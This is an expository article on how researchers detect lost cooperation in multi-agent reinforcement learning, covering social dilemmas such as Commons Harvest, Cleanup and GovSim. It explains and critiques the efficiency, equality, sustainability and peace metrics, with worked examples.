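# Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Training: Outcome Metrics and Tests Against Past and Unfamiliar Agents

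## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the ways cooperation is lost

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. When their interests partly conflict, the agents may learn to cooperate and then stop cooperating later in training, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Some losses of cooperation are easy to see, such as when the agents use up a shared resource and everyone's reward drops. Others stay hidden because the agents still cooperate with one another but could not defend themselves against a selfish newcomer.

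### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of the conflict has two players, each of whom must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. With commonly used payoffs it looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Game theorists label the payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0), and any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. They usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here, 3 against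 2.5), so that players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

Repetition gives a player something to lose. If both players know which round is the last, the standard argument still ends in defection: nothing can follow the last round, so both defect there, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. The argument fails when there is always some chance of another round, because a player can then reward or punish what the partner did earlier. Three strategies are enough to show what this changes. Always defect and always cooperate are what their names suggest, and take no account of the partner. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, the row strategy earns these totals:

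| | vs always cooperate | vs tit-for-tat | vs always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

A constant defector exploits tit-for-tat only in the first round, but it exploits always cooperate in every round. Yet the two strategies earn the same 30 points when they play each other or themselves.

In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat came first, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and partners can easily predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) cautions that no strategy is best against every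 possible set of opponents.

Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3) if they then return to cooperating. If another round follows with probability δ, defecting is worthwhile only when 3δ < 2, so two tit-for-tat players have no incentive to deviate when δ is at least two-thirds. Two players who always defect also have no incentive to deviate, whatever the value of δ. Incentives alone therefore do not determine which of these outcomes a group will reach, or whether it will stay there as learning continues.

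### Cooperation as a learned behaviour

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a single move, but sharing a fishery takes a long series of actions, and a crew has to learn to fish before it can choose to hold back. To capture this, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many time steps in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In such a game, "cooperate" and "defect" describe a policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into actions.

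Cooperativeness then comes in degrees, and researchers have to choose how to measure it. In a game called Gathering, where two players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the players fired. They took peaceful policies from training runs with plentiful apples and aggressive ones from runs with scarce apples, paired them in every combination and averaged the rewards to fill in a payoff table like the one above. A game counts as a sequential social dilemma if the averages satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if the players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to larger groups by plotting what a cooperator and a defector would each earn against the number of other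 players who cooperate.

A drop in cooperation during training can be hard to interpret because agents have to learn how to defect. In Gathering, defecting is harder than cooperating because it requires hitting a moving rival, and Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more. Agents may be peaceful early in training only because they cannot yet defect well, in which case they lose no learned cooperation when they become less peaceful.

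### Commons Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the evidence on cooperation in such games comes from two that are played on a grid, where an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

Commons Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples grow back only near other apples. At each time step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.1 if more than four apples remain within a radius of two squares, 0.05 if three or four remain, 0.01 if one or two remain, and 0 if none do. Once agents have picked a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apple gets the full reward for it but bears only a share of the lost regrowth. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any player it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither player gains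 or loses reward directly, but the target can't harvest while it is out and the shooter spends time aiming.

Later versions differ in ways that affect how to interpret results. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the beam deducts 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so a group's total reward can fall steeply while apples are still plentiful. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used a seven-player version from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent test games.

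In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, agents must work to keep apples growing, whereas in Commons Harvest they must limit how much they harvest. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river away from the field, and they stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whichever agents are in the field. In the successful groups of five that Hughes and colleagues trained, two agents did most of the cleaning, so agents in a cooperative group need not all behave alike.

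### Learning among learners

Most agents in these experiments are independent learners. Each updates its own policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Perolat and colleagues, for example, gave each agent a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of every available action. The agent acts at random on every step at the start of training, but on only one step in ten by the end. On the remaining steps, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

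Each agent's environment includes other agents that are also learning. An agent's expected return can therefore change because the others have updated their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this formally. For example, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round while its partner cooperates, and 0 once the partner learns to defect. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the "moving target problem". Proofs that a single learner will converge to a good policy assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply. Independent learning may then fail to converge, though it can still perform acceptably in practice, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

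Agents usually train by self-play, in which the current agents of one training run play each other, or an agent plays copies of itself. (Willis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for agents that all share one network.) The partners change as the learner changes, and earlier partners are lost unless someone saves them. A checkpoint is a frozen copy of an agent's policy, saved at one moment of training. Since a checkpoint no longer learns, researchers can run it against any partner and compare the scores.

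### Collapse, drift, cycling and forgetting

Collapse is a lasting fall in cooperation from a level the agents had reached earlier in training. Willis and colleagues saw a collapse when they added players to Commons Harvest in stages. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven players, the agents began to strip the patches of apples, and everyone ended up worse off.

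To distinguish a lasting loss of cooperation from an isolated bad test, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, record a loss only at the fifth failed test in a row. They start each run from a checkpoint that demonstrably cooperates and test frozen copies at regular intervals as training continues. They also showed that cooperation can collapse without any change in incentives. They multiplied all rewards by a positive constant, which does not change how strategies compare with one another, and in their main experiments larger constants made some agents lose cooperation more readily. In these agents, the part of the network that predicts future reward could alter the layers that also choose actions. When Hao and colleagues prevented it from altering those layers, cooperation nearly always survived. The result depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates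 the network. Under other settings, either all the agents kept cooperating or even agents without a reward predictor failed.

Cooperation can also collapse while learning remains stable. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents with one shared network to play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Runs with more random exploration during training ended with less cooperation, yet learning settled steadily at a low level of cooperation. Weng and Lee also call this collapse, though they compare runs with different amounts of exploration rather than earlier and later points in one run.

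Drift is policy change that reward neither encourages nor discourages. A tit-for-tat player whose partners always cooperate never retaliates, so its tendency to retaliate against defection can fade without reducing its reward. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes the equivalent in an evolving population, where constant cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players by chance alone.

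Such a population can then start to cycle, passing repeatedly through the same or similar strategies in a similar order. On the ten-round totals above, a lone defector out-earns everyone else once constant cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, and defection spreads. But among defectors, tit-for-tat players earn more once they exceed one-seventeenth of the population, because the 30 points they each earn when they meet outweigh the one point less they earn against a defector than another defector would. If mutation supplies that many, cooperation returns and the sequence can start again. Learning agents update networks instead of reproducing, so this does not prove that they will cycle, but it does show why a short record can mislead. A researcher who stopped watching halfway through a cycle would report a collapse, and even a rule requiring five failed tests cannot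 rule out a slow cycle.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability to deal with a partner the agent once handled well. Suppose an agent in Commons Harvest has learned to drive off a greedy neighbour with the beam, and then trains for a long time among restrained neighbours, where every shot takes time it could spend collecting apples. Shooting now lowers its reward, so the agent learns to stop, and when a greedy neighbour turns up again, it can no longer respond effectively. Reward caused the forgetting in this example, but drift, in which a policy changes without pressure from reward, can also cause it, as when tit-for-tat's retaliation fades.

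### Why one reward curve is not enough

Each agent's reward over time is the obvious thing to track during training, though the same drop can have different causes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fall from 3 points a round to 1 could mean that both players have settled into permanent defection, or that they are at the low point of a cycle. A fall from 3 to 0 could mean that the agent has forgotten how to retaliate, or that it never learned to and its partner has only now started exploiting this. The curve stays flat at 3 if an agent drifts from tit-for-tat to constant cooperation while its partner keeps cooperating.

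An agent's reward curve can rise while cooperation is failing. An agent that starts to exploit a cooperator goes from 3 points to 5, while the pair's total drops from 6 to 5. Willis and colleagues describe the same sequence in Commons Harvest, where overharvesting raised agents' rewards at first but lowered everyone's once all of them did it. Perolat and colleagues concluded that individual rewards are "insufficient to characterize the state of the system".

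Researchers therefore evaluate a trained group in several ways. They measure efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace during ordinary play to see how the group as a whole is faring now. They pair the agents with old checkpoints and agents from outside the training run to see how they fare with partners they no longer meet or have never met. They also examine how the agents would fare against a partner trained to exploit them.

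## Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace: definitions and blind spots

Perolat and colleagues introduced four social outcome metrics for Commons Harvest to summarise how a whole group fared in an episode. Efficiency measures how much the agents earned together, and equality measures how evenly those earnings were spread among them. Sustainability measures how late in the episode the rewards came. Peace measures how much of the time agents stayed in the game instead of sitting out after a hit from the beam. Other researchers have kept the names but changed some of the formulas, so an equality of 0.5 can describe very different groups in two papers.

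### The four formulas

All four metrics are computed from the same record. A group has N agents, and an episode lasts T steps. At step t, agent i receives a reward rᵢ(t) and an observation oᵢ(t), what it can see at that moment. An agent's return, Rᵢ, is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Σ means a sum (Σᵢ over agents, Σₜ over steps), and 𝔼 means an average, usually over many episodes. The letters T, R, P and S do not refer here to the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

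Efficiency, written U for "utilitarian", is the group's total reward per step:

U = 𝔼[ Σᵢ Rᵢ / T ]

Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of time steps, T, instead of the number of players, N. Hughes and colleagues repeat both the description and the formula. The difference matters only when the group size changes, because otherwise each version is a constant multiple of the other. Suppose four agents collect 100 apples each over 1,000 steps, and eight agents on the same map collect 50 each. The total per step is 0.4 both times, while the average per agent halves. Anyone who adds players in stages, as Willis and colleagues did, could therefore report either no change or a steep decline, depending on which version they use.

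Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )

The double sum adds up the absolute differences between the returns of every pair of agents. It counts each pair twice, so the denominator includes a 2 to correct for this. Dividing by the group's total return makes E depend only on each agent's share, so E stays the same if every agent's return doubles. A value of 1 means that all agents earned the same amount.

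Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive:

S = 𝔼[ (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ ], where tᵢ = 𝔼[ t | rᵢ(t) > 0 ]

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i received a positive reward, and S is the average of tᵢ over all agents. If agents harvest steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps, S is about 500. If they harvest steadily until the apples run out at step 200, S is about 100.

Peace is the average number of agents in play:

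P = 𝔼[ NT − Σᵢ Σₜ I(oᵢ(t)) ] / T

I(oᵢ(t)) equals 1 if agent i's observation at step t is the one it gets during a time-out, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes NT, the number of steps that all the agents together could have played, subtracts the steps they missed, and divides by the length of the episode. P is at most N. In an episode of 1,000 steps, each 25-step time-out lowers P by 0.025.

### One example, three outcomes

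Suppose four agents play Commons Harvest for 1,000 steps, with three possible outcomes. In a healthy commons, each agent collects 100 apples at a steady pace and nobody fires the beam. In a collapse, the agents strip the patches early and get 25 apples each, again without firing. In a recovery by exclusion, one agent drives the other three away with the beam and collects 280 apples. The other three each collect 40 and spend half the episode out of the game. The apples last until the end because fewer agents are harvesting at any moment.

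| | Healthy commons | Collapse | Recovery by exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples collected | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 280, 40, 40, 40 |
| Average collection step | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Steps missed, all agents | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| **Efficiency** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| **Sustainability** | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| **Peace** | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

The equality of 0.55 is one minus the Gini coefficient. The dominant agent earned 240 more than each of the other three, so the gaps total 1,440 when each pair is counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 400 = 3,200 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

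Efficiency and sustainability both fall in the collapse, but neither distinguishes the healthy commons from exclusion. Equality and peace do, but both reach their best possible values in the collapse. A researcher who plotted only efficiency and sustainability would see a collapse followed by a full recovery, even though three of the four agents now earn less than half of what they earned in the healthy commons. In Perolat and colleagues' runs, efficiency and sustainability did recover while peace fell.

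### Equal poverty

A collapsed group can score well on equality because the metric doesn't account for how much there was to share. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, found this in GovSim, a simulation where five language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. In the fishery, the agents choose each month how much to catch from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. They still scored 91% on equality, close to the 94% for GPT-4o groups, which sustained the resource longest.

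Groups trained by reinforcement learning show the same pattern. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Commons Harvest. Selfish pairs had an equality of 0.99 and an efficiency of 0.49. Pairs that also received reward for each other's earnings and for sharing evenly had an equality of 0.96 and an efficiency of 0.72. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the small gap in equality means little. But nobody could have told from equality alone that the selfish pairs were earning about a third less.

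Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, compared seven training methods in Commons Harvest. Inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does, produced the most equal groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087. However, these groups were among the poorer performers.

For their main results Kim and Sycara therefore use α-fairness, a family of measures from research on computer networks that combines the amount earned with its distribution. For returns r₁ to r_N the score is the sum of rᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), or the sum of log rᵢ when α = 1. Larger values of α give more weight to the agents who earn least. At α = 0 the score ranks groups by their average return, at α = 1 by the geometric mean of the returns, and as α grows without limit by the lowest return. In the example above, these come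 to:

| | Healthy commons | Collapse | Recovery by exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 25 | 65 |
| Lowest return | 100 | 25 | 40 |

The geometric mean and the lowest return each distinguish all three outcomes, which none of the four original metrics does alone. But both have a weakness in games where agents specialise. If one agent in Cleanup spends the whole episode cleaning the river and eats no apples, both measures drop to zero, however well the other agents do.

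### Monopolies, debts and turn-taking

The lower end of the equality scale also depends on group size. If one agent takes everything, the gaps between agents' returns add up to 2(N − 1) times its return and the denominator is 2N times its return, so the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N and equality is 1/N. Equality is then 0.5 in a group of two, 0.25 in a group of four and 0.08 in a group of twelve, the number of agents in Perolat and colleagues' main experiments. Comparing groups of different sizes on this scale would therefore be misleading.

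Wei and colleagues replace N with N − 1 in the denominator, which multiplies the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1) and makes a monopoly score 0 in a group of any size. In the four-agent example, equality under exclusion drops from 0.55 to 0.4. The effect is largest with two agents. When Wei and colleagues trained two agents in Cleanup and gave each the group's average reward, equality was 0.06, meaning one agent ate nearly all the apples. The same behaviour would score 0.53 on Perolat and colleagues' formula.

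Both versions fail when returns can be negative, as in Hughes and colleagues' games, where an agent hit by the beam is fined. If two agents have returns of 30 and −20, their total is 10 and the formula gives an equality of −1.5. If the returns are 20 and −30, the total is −10 and equality is 3.5, far above the intended maximum of 1. If the total is exactly zero, as in Cleanup when nobody cleans and no apple ever grows, the formula divides by zero, so equality is undefined when cooperation fails completely.

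This problem occurs in real training runs. Wei and colleagues report that all their methods produced negative returns early in training in Cleanup, because untrained agents often fire the punishing beam. The equality curve is meaningless during that period, and a later drop from one of its inflated values would look like a loss of cooperation even though none had occurred.

Fines also distort efficiency. Suppose the four agents in the healthy commons collect their 400 apples but hit each other six times. Each hit removes 51 points from the group's total (50 from the target and 1 from the shooter). That leaves 94 points and an efficiency of 0.094, slightly worse than in the collapse, even though the patches are full. Counting apples separately from reward solves this. Hughes and colleagues plotted apples eaten next to total reward in Commons Harvest and found that some groups kept the apples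 growing but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Calculating equality from apples eaten also avoids negative values, though equality is still undefined when nobody eats any.

The equality score also depends on whether returns are averaged before or after it is computed. Suppose two agents take turns, with one collecting everything in odd episodes and the other in even ones. If a researcher computes equality for each episode and then averages, the result is 0.5, the same as if one agent always collected everything. If the researcher first averages each agent's return over many episodes, the result is 1. Perolat and colleagues addressed this by tracking whether the agent that earned most early in training stayed ahead. Its advantage persisted on a map with one especially rich region but faded on a similar map with equal regions. Agents that take turns may be cooperating, so when equality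 per episode is low, researchers also need to check whether the same agent stays ahead over time.

### Sustainability and the state of the resource

Sustainability measures when agents collect rewards, not how many they collect. If each of the four agents eats only one apple, at step 500, S is 500, the same as in the healthy commons, while efficiency is 0.004. A late start also raises the score. If the agents in Cleanup leave the river dirty until step 800 and then harvest until the end, S is about 900, well above the score of a group that harvests throughout. Values above the midpoint of the episode are therefore no better than values at the midpoint, and usually mean something went wrong early.

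The sustainability metric, S, averages the times at which agents collect rewards. It does not measure how evenly rewards are spread over time, although *Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), describes it that way. An agent that collects half its apples in the first 100 steps and half in the last 100 scores 500, the same as one that collects at a constant rate. The formula also gives every agent the same weight, so an agent that ate one apple influences S as much as one that ate 280. For an agent that ate none, tᵢ is undefined. If one of four agents takes all the apples at a steady pace, S is 500 when the researcher leaves out the other three and 125 when the researcher enters them as zeros.

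The alternative is to observe the resource itself. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report time to depletion for Commons Harvest, or how long the apples last. After an early dip, it settled at 500 steps, the full length of their episodes. In the four-agent example, time to depletion would be 1,000 in the healthy commons and under exclusion, and about 200 in the collapse if the agents harvested at a steady rate until the apples ran out. The measure doesn't depend on who eats or when, and it works even if some agents eat nothing. But a group that never harvests gets the best possible score, and because the measure can't exceed the episode length, it can't distinguish a group that ends with full patches from one that ends with only a few apples left.

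GovSim has a similar measure called survival time. It is the last month, out of 12, in which the stock is above 5 units (5 tons of fish, in the fishery). The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues combine these with a version of efficiency that has a fixed ceiling, which the original lacks: an efficiency of 0.4 apples per step may be excellent on one map and poor on another. Their ceiling comes from the sustainability threshold, the largest amount the group can take without leaving a smaller stock for the next month. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and g is the factor by which the remainder grows, the threshold is

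f(t) = the largest x for which g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)

The remaining fish double each month, so g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. A full lake of 100 tons therefore allows a catch of 50 tons a month, or 600 tons over the year. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of those 600 tons. The formula caps it at 100% because a group could take 50 tons a month for 11 months and then empty the lake in the last, for a total of 650 tons. A group that takes everything in the first month gets 100 tons, an efficiency of 16.7%. Piatti and colleagues report this figure for the models whose groups always collapsed in the first month.

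A group can survive a full run with low efficiency, so survival time alone can miss early damage to the resource. Suppose five agents take 90 tons in the first month. The remaining 10 tons double to 20, and the agents then take 10 tons a month, which the lake can just replace. They survive all 12 months, so the run counts as a success, but their total catch is 200 tons, an efficiency of 33%. The group cooperates in every month after the first, but only to preserve a resource that it has already damaged.

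Over-usage is meant to catch greedy decisions directly. Piatti and colleagues define it as the share of all the agents' monthly harvests that exceed the sustainability threshold:

o = (number of harvests with rᵢ(t) > f(t)) / (N × m)

where m is the survival time in months. Taken literally, the formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Five agents who each take 20 tons would then empty the lake in a month with an over-usage of zero, since none of them took more than 50. If each catch is compared with an equal share of the limit, which is 10 tons, over-usage is 100%. Anyone who reuses the metric should say which threshold they applied.

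Another weakness of over-usage, whichever threshold applies, is that it counts greedy harvests without measuring their size. If a single agent takes the whole lake in the first month, the game ends with an over-usage of 20%, because only one of the five agents overharvested. This can make comparisons between groups misleading. In the reported averages, groups running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had an over-usage of 20% even though they collapsed in the first month every time, while groups running on Qwen 110B survived for 4.5 months on average and had an over-usage of 47%. Over-usage is more useful for finding out who is overharvesting, and when, than for ranking groups.

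### Peace without a time-out, and work nobody sees

The peace formula counts steps in time-out, so it only works in games where the beam removes players. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the target is fined but stays in play, and in Xu and colleagues' version, a hit moves the target to a random starting place. In either game, the formula would return its maximum value of N even if the agents fired at each other constantly.

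Xu and colleagues count shots instead of time-outs, so their measure includes shots that miss and keep nobody out of the game. Neither measure shows why an agent fired. An agent lowers peace by the same amount whether it drives off a neighbour about to take the last apple in a patch or clears out its rivals so that it can strip the patch itself. Peace can therefore fall during a collapse of cooperation, but also when shots are helping to prevent one.

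In Cleanup, the most important act is cleaning the river, which none of the four original metrics measures. Hughes and colleagues added a metric for contribution to the public good, the number of waste cells the group cleans in an episode. They denote it by P, which is also the letter for peace. This metric helps explain a poor harvest. If efficiency and contribution are both low, the agents have stopped maintaining the river. If only efficiency is low, they are cleaning but failing to collect the apples.

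A group total does not show who did the work. Wei and colleagues measure both the amount of cleaning and how evenly the agents share it. For the second measure, they use the equality formula with N − 1, replacing each agent's return with the number of steps it spent cleaning. They tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Agents given the group's average reward cleaned almost as often as those given the altruistic and fair reward (0.28 against 0.30 cleaning actions per step), but earned about 42% less. Equality of labour was 0 with the average reward, meaning that one agent did all the cleaning, and 0.74 with the altruistic and fair reward.

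However, a group can cooperate without sharing labour equally. In Hughes and colleagues' successful groups of five, two agents did most of the cleaning. If they had done all of it in equal shares, the equality of labour would have been 0.25. These groups kept the river clean and earned well, so a low score there reflects a working division of labour. A change in the total amount of cleaning is a better signal of collapse, and the distribution helps to show whether one agent's withdrawal caused the change.

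### Equality or fairness between unequal agents

Equality has a more serious problem when the agents' circumstances differ. If ten agents in Commons Harvest behave identically and collect 100 apples each, but five receive 0.5 points per apple and five receive 1.5, their returns are 50 and 150, and equality is 0.75. The 0.25 shortfall from perfect equality comes entirely from the rules.

Demir and colleagues argue that raw comparisons of reward can even make exploitation look like progress. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma where rewards are years in prison with a minus sign, and agent 2 has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

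| | Rewards of agents 1 and 2 | Gap | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only agent 2 defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The reward gap is smallest when agent 2 defects against a cooperating partner, so penalizing agent 2 for inequality gives it an extra reason to defect. To remove this incentive, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's reward by subtracting its lowest possible reward and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest possible rewards. On this scale, cooperating agents are equal, and an agent that defects against a cooperator stands out. Mutual defection still counts as perfectly equal, at 0.33 each, so rescaling does not help the measure detect when both agents are equally badly off.

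Demir and colleagues apply this idea to the reward that agents learn from, not to the evaluation metrics. An agent's full reward range isn't known in advance in a long game, so they use the lowest and highest values its recent reward has reached so far in the episode. They tested the method in Commons Harvest with five high-reward and five low-reward agents. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. Under a second method that also rewards equal earnings, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones to narrow the gap. With the modified rewards, which also adjusted how strongly each type responded to inequality, this difference in peace disappeared.

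The targeting was visible only because peace was reported separately for each type of agent. A single figure for the group would have shown some fighting, but not who was attacking whom. The same breakdown would help with any of the four metrics when agents have different roles.

It is debatable whether rescaled rewards also measure fairness better. If others always keep an agent away from the apples, its reward hardly varies, so a tiny improvement can take it to the top of its own scale. Rescaling also leaves the initial inequality out of the measure, so an agent that receives a third as much reward for the same work counts as fairly treated if it reaches its own maximum.

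Kim and Sycara take the opposite position in a game called Coins. A red agent and a green agent each earn 1 point for any coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In their version, 15 of every 16 coins are green. They consider equal returns fair, so the green agent must leave some of its coins to the red one even though this lowers the group's total. Demir and colleagues also use Coins but define cooperation as collecting only coins of one's own colour, so by their definition the red agent defects when it takes a green coin, even if this brings the returns closer to equal.

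The choice of standard affects what counts as a collapse. If the agents in Kim and Sycara's game began by sharing the green coins and later collected only their own colours, equality would fall sharply while efficiency rose. By Kim and Sycara's standard, the group would have lost a fair arrangement, but by Demir and colleagues' standard, it would have learned to cooperate.

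## What the metrics show over a training run

One set of scores describes a group at a single moment, so to find out whether agents have stopped cooperating, researchers track the scores throughout training and decide which drops matter. The best-known example is the experiment for which Perolat and colleagues devised the four metrics.

### The 2017 Commons Harvest experiment

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map. Its return improved steadily until it was harvesting at close to the best possible rate without exhausting the apples. An agent could therefore learn restraint when no other agent was there to take the apples it left.

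They then put twelve independent learners on a large open map. Until about episode 900, apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they ran into, yet efficiency was already close to its peak. They learned to head for dense patches. They also learned to stop using the beam, which brought them nothing while apples were plentiful, so peace rose. Sustainability was already falling as the agents got better at harvesting.

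Each agent became better at finding apples, and from about episode 900 they harvested them faster than the apples could grow back. As a result, all of the agents ended up with fewer apples. At the worst point, they had stripped the map by about step 500 and collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500, after the agents discovered that they could knock out rivals competing for scarce apples. Over time they also began to fire when apples were more abundant, and peace declined steadily. Hits kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the patches had time to regrow. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their starting levels.

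Perolat and colleagues trained another group without the beam to see what it contributed. These agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to guard a territory and harvest sustainably inside it. It earned more than the other eleven, which generally used up the apples on the rest of the map.

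### Incentives after 500 and 3,000 episodes

As the agents' policies changed, so did their incentives, which Perolat and colleagues measured with Schelling diagrams. A Schelling diagram treats each player as making a single choice between two policies, in this case one that fires the beam and one that doesn't. It plots the average return from each policy as a line against the number of players who don't fire. If one line is higher everywhere, that policy gives a higher return whatever the others do. The slope of each line shows how players are affected when someone else switches.

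After 500 episodes, both lines sloped downwards, meaning that each player who switched from firing to not firing lowered the earnings of all the others, whether or not they fired.

After 3,000 episodes, a player earned a higher return by firing than by not firing, however many others fired. The only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player can gain by switching alone, was for everyone to fire. But the group's average return was highest when seven players held their fire. The effect of a player switching to holding fire had also changed. Once more than five players were holding their fire, a further switch helped those who still fired and hurt those who didn't.

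The agents therefore now faced a second social dilemma on top of the first. Each gained by firing, although the group would have earned more if some had stopped. A Schelling diagram compares only two policies, so this one can't show whether a third, such as harvesting slowly, would have earned more than either.

### Whether the recovery was cooperation

Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks when describing how the agents dealt with overharvesting, because the agents reduced the number of active harvesters to a level the map could support. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) also attributes the recovery to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes the last phase more favourably, saying that agents balance immediate reward against preserving the commons.

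The group without a beam supports Wu and Silva's reading, since agents that could not exclude one another learned to hold back much less well. Agents showed some restraint inside guarded territories, but an agent that spares an apple in its own territory expects to eat what grows back, so it gives nothing up for the others. Cooperating in a social dilemma means forgoing a private gain that would leave everyone worse off if all pursued it, and these agents pursued a private gain every time they fired the beam. It is therefore more accurate to say that efficiency recovered but cooperation did not, unless cooperation is judged purely by the group's harvest.

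Similarly, the apples lasted in the first phase because the agents were not yet skilled enough to strip the map. The fall at episode 900 left the group worse off, but it was not a loss of learned cooperation.

A more direct test would freeze the policies from the last phase and disable the beam. If the apples still lasted, the agents would have learned restraint. Perolat and colleagues trained a group without a beam, but this doesn't quite answer the question, because those agents may have learned to harvest differently from agents that had one.

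### Later runs, with and without a recovery

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained groups of five agents in Commons Harvest. They expressed sustainability as a share of the episode, so steady harvesting scores 0.5. Groups of selfish agents did well early in training, then harvested faster and faster and ended with a score of 0.1.

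In other groups, four of the five agents received extra reward for matching how well or badly the fifth, selfish agent treated others. One version measured this by how many apples remained around each apple an agent ate. The other used a network that learned to predict how one agent's actions affect another's future reward. In both versions, sustainability and total reward went through the same early fall but then rose again. This recovery came from restraint, since the selfish agent had a reason to spare apples: if it took too many, the other four would too.

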